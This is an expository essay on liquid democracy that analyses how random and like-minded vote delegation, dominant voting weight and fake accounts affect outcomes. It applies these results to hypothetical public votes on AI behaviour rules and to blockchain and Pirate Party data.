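So far in this model, every delegated vote has gone straight to an active voter. The 2021 paper treats passing votes through other delegators as another way to reach the same random distribution, but a chain of delegators can deliver several votes together.

Suppose Ana and Ben each delegate to one of the other four people at random, including each other. The chance that one active voter receives both votes rises from one in three to nine in sixteen, and A's chance falls from 63.2% to 62.1%. One time in sixteen, Ana and Ben choose each other and neither vote reaches an active voter. LiquidFeedback ignores loops like this, as Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) note in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*. Chains of delegation can make the effect larger but cannot reverse it, because the proof of the equal-weight theorem works for any distribution of votes that delegation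 produces.

How much weight one person can accumulate through chains of delegation depends on whom people can choose. In one model from Halpern and colleagues, less competent people are more likely to delegate, and delegators choose at random from the whole group. With high probability, nobody's weight then grows faster than the logarithm of the number of people, so multiplying the population by a thousand adds only a fixed amount to the limit.

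In the model of Gölz and colleagues, people join one at a time and can delegate only to someone who has already joined. Early members therefore have longer to attract delegations, directly or through others. The largest weight any member holds grows at least as fast as some power of the group's size. If half of the newcomers delegate, each to a random existing member, the first member would have about 1,100 votes on average by the time the group reaches a million. That is far more than most members have, but only about 0.1% of the total.

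Gölz and colleagues also propose a way to spread votes more evenly without a cap. Each delegator names two people they would trust, and the system chooses between them to keep the largest weight low. In their model, with unbiased choices, the largest weight grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the group's size. Unlike a cap, this method does not discard votes because a delegate already has too many, but it requires delegators to find a second person they trust.

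### Large publics

A vote among a chatbot's users could have millions of active voters. Suppose each has a 55% chance of opposing a rule against one-sided persuasion. Under direct voting, the rule would pass about 16% of the time with 101 active voters and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001. If an equal number of people each delegated their vote to a random active voter, those chances would rise to about 18% and 0.2%. Delegation roughly triples the rule's chance in the larger group, but the rule would still almost always fail.

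Gersbach and colleagues prove that with equal weights, A's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of active voters grows, however many people delegate. With a million active voters and a p of 55%, about 550,000 would favour A and 450,000 would favour B. If fewer than 100,000 people delegated, A would win even if all their votes went to B's supporters. If more people delegated, A would still almost certainly win, because each delegated vote has about a 55% chance of going to one of A's supporters. A million random delegations would add about 100,000 votes to A's lead, give or take a couple of thousand.

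In large groups whose members start with equal weight, random delegation has almost no effect on either the ex-ante minority or the ex-ante majority. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that such groups should decide whether to allow delegation on other grounds, such as financial incentives. For a vote on AI behaviour, a better reason might be that delegation lets busy people take part. The small benefit to the minority would matter more on a panel of 20 people than in a vote among all users.

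The closer the contest, the larger the group must be for the effect to vanish. With a million active voters and a p of 50.05%, A's expected lead is 1,000 votes, about the size of a typical random fluctuation. B would win about 16% of the time under direct voting, the same as with 101 voters and a p of 55%, and random delegation could add two or three percentage points to B's chance. This calculation assumes that voters' preferences are independent, which is a much stronger assumption for a million people than for a small committee.

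The result for large groups also requires delegators to have equal weight, an assumption Shahkar lists for the 2021 theorem. Suppose 1,001 active voters have one vote each, and a single delegator has 2,000. Whoever receives those 2,000 votes decides the result alone, so if p is 55%, A's chance drops from over 99.9% to 55%. This can't happen in a public vote that gives each person one vote, but it can in a blockchain organisation that gives members votes in proportion to their tokens, and it could if an AI company gave its customers votes in proportion to their spending.

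## When one voter starts with most of the weight

Suppose an AI company gives its customers votes in proportion to their spending, and one of them has spent more than all the other active voters combined. That customer decides the result alone. This is the dominant-weight case, in which one active voter holds more than half of all the weight before delegation. Option A then wins exactly when that voter favours it, which happens with probability p.

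Gersbach and colleagues prove that random delegation then either raises A's chance of winning or leaves it at p, the opposite of the equal-weight result. The theorem, which first appeared in Shahkar's thesis, holds for any number of delegators, whatever their weights.

In the blockchain paper's example, three active voters, here called Dev, Eva and Chloe, start with one, two and four votes respectively. Ana and Ben have one vote each and delegate at random, and p is 60%.

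| Who receives the delegated votes | Probability | Weights of Dev, Eva and Chloe | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe receives both | 1/9 | 1, 2, 6 | 60% |
| Chloe and Dev receive one each | 2/9 | 2, 2, 5 | 60% |
| Chloe and Eva receive one each | 2/9 | 1, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Dev and Eva receive one each | 2/9 | 2, 3, 4 | 64.8% |
| Dev receives both | 1/9 | 3, 2, 4 | 64.8% |
| Eva receives both | 1/9 | 1, 4, 4 | 64.8% |

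Chloe loses sole control when neither delegator picks her, which happens in four of the nine equally likely outcomes. Any two voters can then outvote the third, as they could with equal weights. A's overall chance rises from 60% to about 62.1%.

A heavier delegator can have a larger effect, up to a point. Shahkar considers three voters with weights of one, one and five, and a delegator with four votes. Two times in three, those votes go to one of the lighter voters, which makes the weights one, five and five, so nobody dominates. With p at 60%, A's chance rises to 63.2%. But if the delegator had 100 votes, whoever received them would dominate, and A's chance would stay at 60%.

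### Why a dominant voter is worst for A

Gersbach and colleagues prove the theorem by pairing groups of supporters, much as they do for equal weights. An example shows more directly why it holds. Suppose six of ten active voters favour A. If one of the ten dominates, that person is among the six 60% of the time, so A wins 60% of the time.

Without a dominant voter, A loses only if its four opponents outweigh its six supporters. Two groups of four with no members in common cannot both hold more than half the weight, so any two groups of four that could win must share a member. The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, a standard result in combinatorics, implies that at most 40% of the possible groups of four can meet this condition. A's six supporters therefore win at least 60% of the time, averaged over all the possible groups of six. The same is true for B when it has six supporters, but B has six supporters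 less often than A does because p is above one half.

The argument needs every active voter to have the same probability p of being right. Suppose Chloe, Dev and Eva vote on a question with a correct answer, and Chloe is right 90% of the time while Dev and Eva are each right 60% of the time. If Chloe has enough weight to decide alone, the group is right 90% of the time. If delegation leaves any two of them able to outvote the third, the group is right only 79.2% of the time. Strnad points out that the best-informed person should decide alone if their ideal weight, log(p/(1 − p)), exceeds everyone else's combined.

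### What the minority loses

When one voter holds most of the weight, B's chance is 1 − p, the highest that any distribution of weights can give it in this model. In the three-voter example, delegation lowers B's chance from 40% to 37.9%, which is still above the 35.2% it would have with equal weights and no delegation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that delegation is bad for minorities wherever power is concentrated, because delegation removes only part of an advantage that B had because one person held most of the votes.

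The potential loss is much larger in a big group. Suppose one customer has 2,000 votes, 1,000 others have one vote each, and each customer has a 55% chance of opposing a rule that bans one-sided political persuasion (option B). The table shows roughly how likely the rule is to pass as more people, with one vote each, delegate at random to these 1,001 active voters.

| Delegators | Largest customer's share of the weight | Chance that the rule passes |
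|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.3% |

With 5,000 delegators, the largest customer has lost its majority but still decides almost every vote. The other customers cast about 6,000 votes and split roughly 3,300 to 2,700, a lead of 600 that the largest customer can easily overturn with its roughly 2,000 votes. A's chance rises little until the others' typical lead approaches 2,000 votes. A company would therefore learn little about whether one customer still controlled its votes by checking whether anyone held more than half the weight.

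As the number of equal-weight delegators grows, A's chance also approaches the level it has under equal weights. Gersbach and colleagues prove this for any starting weights, as long as the number of active voters is odd. Random delegation can therefore matter far more when one voter starts with most of the weight than in a large group that starts with equal weights.

A dominant voter could also give up control voluntarily. In one of Strnad's examples, 3,000 people have one vote each, and each is right about 52.5% of the time. One other voter has 27,000 votes and is right 73.1% of the time. If that voter casts all 27,000, the group is also right 73.1% of the time. If that voter casts only ten, the group is right 99.7% of the time, because the others' independent judgements now count.

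Strnad assumes that everyone wants the correct answer. On a question of values such as the persuasion question, a dominant voter who wants to win has no reason to hold back. The example also depends on the 3,000 judging independently. If they all relied on the same online post, they would act as a single voter with 3,000 votes, and the group would be right only 52.5% of the time.

### Does one-person control protect anyone?

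When one voter dominates, B's chance of winning matches its expected support, as it would if one ballot were drawn at random. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends the random draw, which he calls "lottery voting", and stresses that it gives every voter an equal chance of deciding the result. A dominant voter, by contrast, is certain to decide it. Saunders accepts that a system can be democratic despite small inequalities in voting weight, but thinks inequality threatens democracy when it leaves other people with effectively no influence, as it might if one person had a million votes.

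In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons measure a group's effective power by the chance of winning that it can guarantee its chosen option, whatever everyone else does. If one ballot drawn at random decides the result, 40% of the voters can guarantee their option a 40% chance by all voting for it. Under majority rule with equal weights, a group of 40%, or even 49%, can't guarantee its option any chance of winning.

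When one voter holds most of the weight, the others cannot guarantee any outcome, even if they all agree. In the customer example before delegation, all 1,000 smaller customers could want the rule and still lose. Once the largest customer announces an opinion, B's chance changes from 45% to either zero or 100%, whereas a random draw would still give B's supporters a chance in proportion to their numbers.

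A dominant voter also offers little of the other kinds of protection. People who want to change a rule's wording have only one person to persuade, which might suit a small group with good access to that person but would leave others with little reason to take part in the discussion. A guarantee against certain losses would work only if the dominant voter could not vote to remove it. The high chance of winning is therefore mathematically real, but it reliably protects only the dominant voter.

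### Between equal weights and one-person control

Most real distributions of voting weight fall between the two cases that the theorems cover. Gersbach and colleagues simulated these intermediate cases by generating 400 sets of weights for ten active voters, drawing each weight at random between zero and one. They calculated A's chance of winning for each set, with p at 70%, and then measured the correlation between that chance and the inequality of the weights. A correlation of −1 would mean that A's chance fell in a straight line as inequality rose, and zero would mean no linear relationship.

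The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same weight and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. The Hoover index is the share of all weight that would have to move between voters to make everyone equal. Variance measures how widely the weights spread around their average, and the Theil index is an inequality measure based on information theory. The table also includes Shahkar's earlier simulation of 1,000 sets of weights, which used the highest Shapley–Shubik index. This measures how often the most powerful voter would tip the result if people joined a side in random order.

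| Measure of inequality | Correlation with A's chance, Gersbach and colleagues | Correlation with A's chance, Shahkar |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | −0.96 | −0.966 |
| Hoover index | −0.94 | Not measured |
| Theil index | −0.80 | Not measured |
| Variance | −0.61 | −0.972 |
| Highest Shapley–Shubik index | Not measured | −0.843 |

Both simulations support the general finding that balanced weights favour the ex-ante majority. The large difference for variance probably comes from how the researchers scaled the weights. Shahkar made each set add up to one, but the later simulation did not. Doubling everyone's weight quadruples the variance without changing who wins, so variance is a poor guide unless the totals are the same. The Theil formula printed in the blockchain paper leaves out a division by the average weight, so it has a similar problem.

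A more serious limitation is that the 400 sets almost certainly included no dominant voter. If ten people's weights are drawn evenly between zero and one, the chance that one person outweighs the other nine is about one in 363,000. The simulation therefore covers moderate inequality but provides little evidence about groups in which one person comes close to a majority, as can happen when votes follow wealth. It also drew weights at random instead of modelling delegation, so it cannot show how often delegation makes weights more equal.

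In *Measuring a Priori Voting Power*, Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert (2023) extended the Banzhaf index to cover delegation and calculated how often each of 13 voters could change the result. One voter had three votes, two had two votes and the other ten had one. Without delegation, the heaviest voter could change the result 51.1% of the time and a voter with one vote 14.8% of the time. When everyone had a 50% chance of delegating to another voter chosen at random, the figures were 42.4% and 21.2%, so delegation narrowed the gap considerably.

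The effect was different when only three people could receive delegations. A proxy who started with one vote could change the result 30.3% of the time, up from 14.8%, while the figure for a voter with two votes who could not receive any more fell from 30.6% to 20.6%. For an AI company, the choice of who may act as a proxy could matter as much as the initial distribution of votes.

Gersbach and colleagues leave open whether any measure of balance always ranks distributions of weight in the same order as A's chance of winning. No measure that uses only the weights can do this. Suppose seven voters share 11 votes. If their weights are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, A's chance is 68.5% when p is 60% and 94.5% when p is 80%. If their weights are 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, those chances are 68.8% and 94.1%. The second distribution is better for A at the lower p and worse at the higher one, so no single ranking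 of the two distributions can be right at both values of p.

This happens because the second distribution lets two people outvote five, while the first has more groups of three that can outvote four. When p is high, B rarely has three or more supporters, so the pair's power lowers A's chances more than the groups of three do. A measure that included p might still rank distributions correctly, but an organisation would have to estimate p before every vote to use it. The differences here are also small, so the Gini coefficient may be accurate enough for many purposes.

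### A single heavy delegator

Delegation can also create a dominant voter where none existed. In the earlier example of 1,001 equal voters, one delegator with 2,000 votes cut A's chance to 55%.

Gersbach and colleagues show that a single delegator can lower A's chance of winning by as much as 1 − p, from close to 100% in a large group with equal weights to p once one voter dominates. Having many small delegators does not necessarily prevent this, because a delegator who outweighs all the other delegators and active voters combined always creates a dominant voter.

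The blockchain paper advises small, balanced communities to forbid delegation, citing a possible loss of up to 50 percentage points. But losses close to that size are possible only in large groups where p is barely above one half. With three active voters, a heavy delegator can lower A's chance of winning by at most about 10 points, and with ten, by at most about 20. A small panel may still have good reason to avoid delegation, but one heavy delegator is more dangerous in a large group.

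One remedy is to make heavy delegators divide their votes. If the delegator with 2,000 votes gave 100 each to 20 active voters chosen at random, A's chance would be about 75%. Giving everyone roughly two votes would bring it back above 99%. Strnad describes something similar at the venture capital firm a16z, which has handed much of its voting weight in several blockchain projects to non-profits, start-ups, university organisations and others. This works only if the recipients are independent, and Strnad warns that those hoping to keep their delegated votes may be tempted to vote as the firm would like.

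Long chains of delegation could in principle create a dominant voter too, but this is less likely if people often vote for themselves. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) models delegators who can suspend a delegation and vote directly. If ten people form a chain and each delegates only half the time, the chain adds slightly less than one vote, on average, to the final proxy's weight, compared with ten if everyone always delegates.

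But that limit applies to each chain separately. A celebrity with 10,000 direct followers, each delegating half the time, would still receive about 5,000 votes. The limit is also an average, and a heavy delegator needs to delegate only once to decide an important vote.

### Fake accounts

Random delegation also rewards people for pretending to be many voters, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the model, every account that votes is equally likely to receive a delegated vote, regardless of its starting weight. Someone could therefore split a single token among hundreds of accounts and collect most of the delegations.

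Suppose 20 honest people vote directly with one vote each, 30 others delegate one vote each at random, and an attacker divides one vote among 180 accounts. The attacker controls 90% of the accounts that can receive votes and would receive 27 of the 30 delegations on average. About 93% of the time, the attacker would hold more than half of the total weight.

Gersbach and colleagues treat this as another dominant-weight case, in which A's chance falls to p, and conclude that a system unable to prevent such attacks should forbid delegation. The damage could be worse than they suggest, because A's chance is p only if nobody knows which option the dominant voter prefers. A person who creates 180 accounts to influence a vote has probably already chosen a side. If the attacker wants B and gains control, A has no chance.

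The blockchain paper lists several safeguards. Snapshot, a voting platform, counts only the tokens each account held before a vote was announced, so accounts created afterwards have no effect. Project Catalyst, a programme connected to the Cardano blockchain, requires people to register first and reveals the exact voting and counting rules only after registration closes. Other systems could require people to hold tokens for a minimum period, or link each account to a verified identity.

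None of these would transfer perfectly to a public vote on AI behaviour. A patient attacker could open accounts months in advance, and secret counting rules would make it hard for people to decide whether to delegate. Identity checks seem the most reliable option, but some users would be reluctant to give an AI company their documents, and others would not have suitable ones.

*Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that bots generated 76% of the responses when the UK government asked for views on creating a smoke-free generation. The 2023 consultation received almost 120,000 responses, and nearly all of the fake ones opposed restrictions on vapes, according to *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Officials identified the fake responses and left them out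 of their analysis.

Excluding fake accounts would be harder in a delegated vote. If 76% of the accounts open to delegation were fake, random delegation would send them about 76% of the delegated votes, all of which might come from real people. Deleting the accounts after the count would also discard those people's votes. The organisers would have to either find the fake accounts before delegation began or return the votes and give the delegators time to choose again.

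## What changes when people choose like-minded proxies

The theorems on equal and dominant voting weight share five premises:

- The vote is between two options.
- Active voters' opinions are independent.
- Every active voter has the same probability p of favouring option A.
- Delegators choose their proxies blindly.
- Delegators would abstain if they could not delegate.

The theorems don't apply when there are more than two options, and relaxing any of their other premises can reverse at least one theorem. Of these premises, blind choice of a proxy probably matters most in a public vote, because many delegators would look for someone who agrees with them.

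### More than two options

A real vote on the persuasion question might offer a full ban on one-sided political persuasion, a ban that exempts campaigns, and no ban. Suppose 40% of people put the full ban first, 35% the ban with an exemption and 25% no ban, and those who want no ban prefer the exemption to a full ban. The full ban has the most first choices, but 60% of people would rather have the exemption than the full ban, so it is unclear which option is the ex-ante minority. Delegators also have more to check, because a proxy who shares their first choice may disagree about the second. Gersbach and colleagues leave votes with more than two options to future research.

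Splitting the decision into several logically connected yes-or-no votes creates a different problem, because a person who delegates them to different proxies can end up with contradictory votes. Christoff and Grossi examine this in *Liquid Democracy: An Analysis in Binary Aggregation and Diffusion* (2016). Suppose everyone agrees that an AI tutor should launch if and only if it is accurate and safe. Ana delegates the accuracy question to Ben, the safety question to Chloe and the launch decision to Dev. Ben and Chloe vote yes, but Dev doubts that the tutor is safe and votes no. Each proxy has a consistent view, but Ana has in effect declared the tutor accurate and safe while opposing its launch.

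### When opinions move together

In their 2021 paper, Gersbach and colleagues give an example in which their theorem fails when opinions are not independent. Option B always has two supporters among the active voters. Option A has four supporters 60% of the time and one otherwise, so it wins 60% of direct votes.

An added delegator who chooses at random cannot change the result when A leads four to two. When A trails two to one, the delegator has a one-in-three chance of picking A's only supporter, which produces a tie that A wins half the time. A's overall chance of winning therefore rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 66.7%.

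A gains because it wins comfortably and loses narrowly. Random delegation mostly overturns close results, so it hurts whichever option tends to win by small margins. With independent opinions and equal weights, narrow wins are more common for A than for B, but when opinions move together, they can be more common for B. Gersbach and colleagues note that A's gain can approach 25 percentage points. This could happen if A won easily about half the time and otherwise lost by one vote in a large group, with enough delegators to turn each narrow defeat into nearly a coin toss.

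Opinions about AI may well move together, because people read the same news about a model's failures and might ask the same chatbot for advice. Suppose 14 members of a 21-person panel oppose the persuasion rule and seven support it, but a scandal over AI-written campaign messages has a 40% chance of persuading four opponents to change sides before the vote. The rule would then pass by 11 votes to ten. Adding one random delegator raises the opponents' chance of winning from 60% to about 69.5%.

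If the panel instead starts at 11 to ten against the rule, the same scandal would produce a 14–7 vote in favour. The delegator can now overturn only the opponents' narrow win, so the opponents' chance of winning falls from 60% to about 45.7%. Giving one vote to someone at random makes them likely to lose instead of likely to win.

Shared opinions also undermine the result that A almost always wins in a large group. Suppose there are a million active voters, and a scandal would raise support for the rule from 45% to 55%. If the chance of a scandal is 40%, each voter has a 51% chance of opposing the rule. The rule would almost certainly fail if voters' opinions were independent, but because a scandal shifts them together, it passes 40% of the time. Random delegation hardly changes that figure.

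Strnad shows that on factual questions, as few as eleven poorly informed voters who all rely on the same post can outvote an expert whose vote counts ten times as much as each of theirs.

### Voters with different leanings

Unequal values of p matter on questions of opinion as well as fact. Suppose three people vote on whether to allow the AI tutor. One works for the company and is certain to vote yes. The other two are parents, each with a 30% chance of voting yes. Under direct voting, the tutor is approved if at least one parent votes yes, which happens 51% of the time.

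Two delegators now each choose one of the three panel members at random. If they pick different people, any two panel members can still outvote the third, and the chance of approval stays at 51%. If they pick the same person, that person decides alone, and the chance is the average of 100%, 30% and 30%, or 53.3%. Overall, delegation raises the chance to about 51.8%. This tiny increase helps the option that was already more likely to win. The equal-weight theorem rules out such an effect when everyone has the same p.

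### Finding a proxy who agrees

In a vote on AI behaviour, people could delegate to a politician, a campaign group or a friend whose opinion they already know.

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 450 favour A and 550 favour B. 300 of A's supporters and 200 of B's vote directly, and the other 500 people delegate. The table shows what happens when different proportions of the delegators on each side find a proxy who agrees with them.

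| What the 500 delegators do | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain, as under direct voting | 300 | 200 | A |
| Choose at random | About 600 | About 400 | A |
| 60% find a like-minded proxy | 530 | 470 | A |
| 75% find a like-minded proxy | 500 | 500 | Tie |
| 90% find a like-minded proxy | 470 | 530 | B |
| All find a like-minded proxy | 450 | 550 | B |

Random delegation reproduces the 60–40 split among active voters, so about 210 of the 350 votes from B's delegators go to A. Like-minded delegation reproduces the split in the whole group, which helps whichever side makes up a smaller share of active voters than of the whole group.

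In this example, that side is B, which most people want even though it is the ex-ante minority among active voters. But like-minded delegation can also hurt a minority that turns out in large numbers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people want a strict rule about the AI tutor and 280 of them vote, while only 250 of the 700 opponents do. The rule passes 280 to 250 under direct voting, but fails 700 to 300 if the non-voters delegate to people who agree with them. Parents of young children might be such a minority, since they have more reason than most people to vote.

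Like-minded delegation can also reverse the equal-weight theorem's result. Suppose there are three active voters and two delegators, each with a 60% chance of favouring A over B. If the delegators choose proxies who agree with them, the result is the same as if all five had voted, and A has a 68.3% chance of winning. That chance would be 64.8% if the delegators abstained and 63.2% if they delegated at random. Compared with abstention, like-minded delegation therefore lowers B's chance of winning, while random delegation raises it.

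In the 1,000-person example, B wins only if more than 75% of delegators on each side find a like-minded proxy. The threshold is higher if A's supporters find like-minded proxies more easily, perhaps because the best-known candidates favour A. If all of A's delegators find one, B wins only if more than about 86% of its own do.

Long chains of delegation make voters less likely to agree with their final proxy. Suppose each person in a chain has a 90% chance of agreeing with the next, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the chain. The first person's chance of agreeing with the final proxy is then 82% after two links, 75.6% after three and 70.5% after four. B would narrowly win if every delegated vote passed through three links, but would lose if every one passed through four.

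### People who would have voted anyway

What counts as direct voting depends on the assumption that delegators would otherwise abstain. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* points out that a delegation on LiquidFeedback does not show that someone intends to abstain. People often set up a default delegation before an issue arises, as a backup in case they do not vote. They therefore choose a delegate without knowing every issue that person will vote on for them. Ana might choose Ben for his views on privacy and later find him casting her vote on political persuasion.

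Some people who delegate would probably have voted if delegation hadn't been an option. Strnad notes that participants in one of the delegation experiments mentioned earlier delegated two to three times as often as they should have in theory.

In the equal-weight case, random delegation helps B more when the delegators would otherwise have voted than when they would have abstained. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of favouring A. B wins 31.7% of the time if all five vote, and 36.8% of the time if two of them delegate at random instead. That is a gain of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the two would otherwise have abstained.

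The result of the dominant-weight theorem can reverse when delegators would otherwise have cast their own votes. In the earlier example, Dev, Eva and Chloe have one, two and four votes, and random delegation by Ana and Ben raises A's chance from 60% to 62.1%. If Ana and Ben had voted themselves, Chloe would have had only four of nine votes and could not have decided alone. A's chance would then have been 63.6%, so delegation lowers it to 62.1%.

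### What delegators need to know

People who want a like-minded proxy may still have to weigh agreement against expertise. In *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018) model people who are unsure which of two options they would prefer if they knew more. In the model, voting takes effort, and each person knows how likely potential proxies are to share their aims and to judge correctly.

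Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of identifying the option that suits her best. An expert identifies their own best option 90% of the time and has an 80% chance of wanting the same thing as Ana. The chance that the expert votes in her interests is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, so she should delegate. If the chance of shared aims is only 60%, the expert votes in her interests 58% of the time, and she should vote for herself unless voting takes too much effort.

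Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, study electorates that mix two types of voters: truth-seekers, who want the option that the facts favour, and partisans, who want the same option whatever the facts are. Truth-seekers who cannot tell the two types apart may delegate to a partisan by mistake. The researchers compare equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which no voter could do better by being the only one to change. They prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, even when voters' types are private.

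However, the worst equilibrium with delegation is worse than the best one without it. People may delegate too many votes to a few proxies, and nobody can fix this alone. When voters' types are public, at least one very well-informed truth-seeker makes it easier for people to settle on a good equilibrium. That could help with a technical question about an AI model. On the persuasion question, many voters would resemble partisans because they disagree about values, and a delegator would have to know which side a proxy was on.

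Strnad is more sceptical about delegation. In the earlier example of 3,000 people and one better-informed voter, the group's chance of being right falls from 99.7% to 73.1% if everyone delegates to that voter, even though they have correctly identified the best-informed person.

Strnad proposes partial abstention as an alternative to delegation. People cast only as many of their votes as their accuracy justifies, which requires them to know how accurate they are and to agree on a common scale. To improve the result by delegating, most people would need to know who else will vote, how many votes each person will cast and how accurate each person is. They would also need to know what the other delegators have done, which is impossible if everyone delegates at once.

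The argument for abstention is strong when everyone wants the same correct answer, but much weaker when people disagree about values. In the 1,000-person example, B wins if everyone who delegates finds a like-minded proxy. If its 350 less active supporters abstain instead, B loses and the group gets a choice that most of its members oppose.

Strnad also suggests dividing votes among several proxies, which could help people pursuing their own preferences if the system lets them split their votes. Suppose three proxies have independent chances of 80%, 70% and 70% of voting as Ana would like. Under Strnad's formula, Ana would give the first proxy about 45% of her votes and the others about 27.5% each. A majority of her votes would then go to her preferred option 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% if she gave them all to the first proxy.

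People with unusual opinions may have no suitable proxy. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) places people on a line from 0 to 1 according to their views. Each person names a default proxy without knowing who will vote, and nobody wants a proxy whose views are too far from their own. In simulations, people who kept adjusting their choices always reached an equilibrium, although the researchers prove that some groups have none. Total satisfaction in these equilibria was often close to the maximum.

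A high total can still leave some people poorly represented. In one of the paper's examples, six people hold positions at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and none will accept a proxy more than 0.25 away. The person at 0.8 could delegate to the one at 0.6, but that person rarely votes and would pass the vote on to someone at 0.5, who is too far away. The person at 0.8 does better by naming nobody, but they vote only 30% of the time, so their vote goes unused the other 70%. The people at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 delegate to one another in a circle, and one of them votes often, so their votes go unused only about 11% of the time.

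### Do delegators find proxies who agree with them?

The most relevant study found so little direct evidence that its main conclusion is hard to assess. For *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) collected posts from the discussion forums of 14 DAOs, online organisations whose members usually vote with tokens. They linked forum users to accounts on Tally, a website where token holders choose proxies, and used language models to infer people's interests from their posts. In the abstract, they describe delegations as "frequently misaligned" with token holders' priorities.

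The analysis covered only 391 of the 86,445 accounts listed on Tally. Of these, 236 had posted on the forum of one organisation, the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names. The matching method relied heavily on those names, which probably explains the imbalance. The method also started from Tally's list of potential proxies, so the results are weaker evidence about the people who delegate to them.

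The measure of interests is indirect too. Messias and Ide group people by the subjects they discuss, such as treasury management or technical upgrades, but two people who care about the treasury may want opposite things. The paper does not report the share of delegators whose proxies agreed with them. The groups are also unclear, since the paper describes five but gives sizes for only four, which already add up to 391.

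The study is more persuasive about why a like-minded proxy would be hard to find. Tally lets people sort candidates by voting weight, by number of delegators or at random, but does little to help them compare opinions. Messias and Ide point to Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares people's answers to political questions with parties' positions. Organisers of a vote on AI behaviour could ask potential proxies to answer the persuasion and tutoring questions before delegation opens, then show each delegator which proxies gave answers similar to their own.

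Delegators seem to respond to prominence and past success. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied decentralised finance organisations, which run financial services on blockchains. Accounts that had put forward a proposal received about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that never had, and accounts whose proposals had won approval received about 31 times as many as others. These figures do not show whether delegators agreed with the proposals or just recognised the names behind them.

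The large venture capital firm a16z did end up with allies who usually voted the same way. In the 11 final-stage votes it cast, an affiliated account opposed it only once. The firm may have chosen people who already agreed with it, or they may have felt pressure to vote with it. Ordinary delegators have neither the firm's resources for choosing proxies nor its influence over them.

A proxy who starts out like-minded may not stay that way. Messias and Ide cite research by Fang and colleagues, who found that receiving delegations makes people more active but can also lead them to follow the majority. That would be a particular problem for B's supporters, whose proxies might come to favour A.

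Some researchers assume that delegators resemble their proxies to some degree, instead of measuring whether they agree. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses survey data to simulate delegators who tend to choose proxies of a similar age, from the same district and with similar politics. People tend to associate with others like themselves, so this is more realistic than assuming they choose at random. But two neighbours who support the same party may still disagree about whether an AI model should write one-sided speeches.

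Organisers could measure agreement directly by asking a sample of delegators how they would vote and comparing the answers with their proxies' ballots. In the 1,000-person example, B would lose by 20 votes if 70% of delegators on each side had a like-minded proxy and win by 20 if 80% did.

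## How delegation has spread or concentrated weight in practice

If a million people delegated at random to a million active voters, the votes would spread so evenly that the side expected to have fewer supporters would gain almost nothing. In practice, people often delegate to names they recognise, and many pick the same ones. Records from a German political party and dozens of blockchain organisations show how concentrated voting weight has become, and give some idea of how much of that concentration predates delegation.

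### Measuring concentration

The Gini coefficient, which rises from 0 towards 1 as inequality grows, depends heavily on whom researchers include. In the earlier example, Chloe casts three votes and Dev and Eva cast one each. The coefficient is 0.27 among these three voters, but 0.56 if Ana and Ben, who cast none, are included. If a million people delegate to nine proxies who each hold equal weight, the coefficient is 0 among the proxies and above 0.9999 among the whole million.

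Another measure is the smallest number of people who together hold more than half the weight, which blockchain researchers call the Nakamoto coefficient. It is 1 for Chloe's group and 5 for the nine equal proxies. This number is easier to interpret because it shows how few people could control a majority vote, but it is 1 whether the largest proxy holds 51% of the weight or 99%.

A person's weight can also differ greatly from their power to change a result. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three people hold five, four and one votes. If a proposal needs more than half of the ten votes, it passes only with the support of the person with five and at least one of the others, so the person with four votes has no more power than the person with one. By the Banzhaf index, the person with five votes can change the result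 75% of the time, and each of the others 25% of the time.

Kling and colleagues also separate potential power from exercised power. A proxy has potential power when the other votes are close enough for the proxy to decide the result. The proxy exercises that power only by reversing the result the other votes would have produced.

### The Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 to survey its members and develop its programme. Every member started with one vote, so any inequality in voting weight came from delegation. This makes the party a better guide to a public vote on AI behaviour than organisations that give wealthier members more votes.

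Kling and colleagues analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The data covered 13,836 users, 6,517 proposals, 14,964 delegations and almost half a million votes. Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The Gini coefficient of received delegations rose over time as delegations became concentrated on a few popular proxies, while the share of people who delegated to each other fell.

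Removing every delegated vote would have left 84.9% of the results unchanged, so delegation changed about 15% of them. Removing these votes is close to the comparison in the theorems, where delegators would otherwise abstain. The changes did not always favour the side with fewer active voters. Proposals typically needed two-thirds support, so one with 60% of the direct votes would fail without delegation but might pass with it, which would help the larger side. Kling and colleagues do not report how many of the changed results were like this.

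People with many delegations, or "super-voters", sided with the majority of voters more often than other people did. On average, they reversed results only about a third as often as they could have. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely. Votes on the platform were public, and the researchers suspect that this put pressure on super-voters not to defeat a proposal single-handedly.

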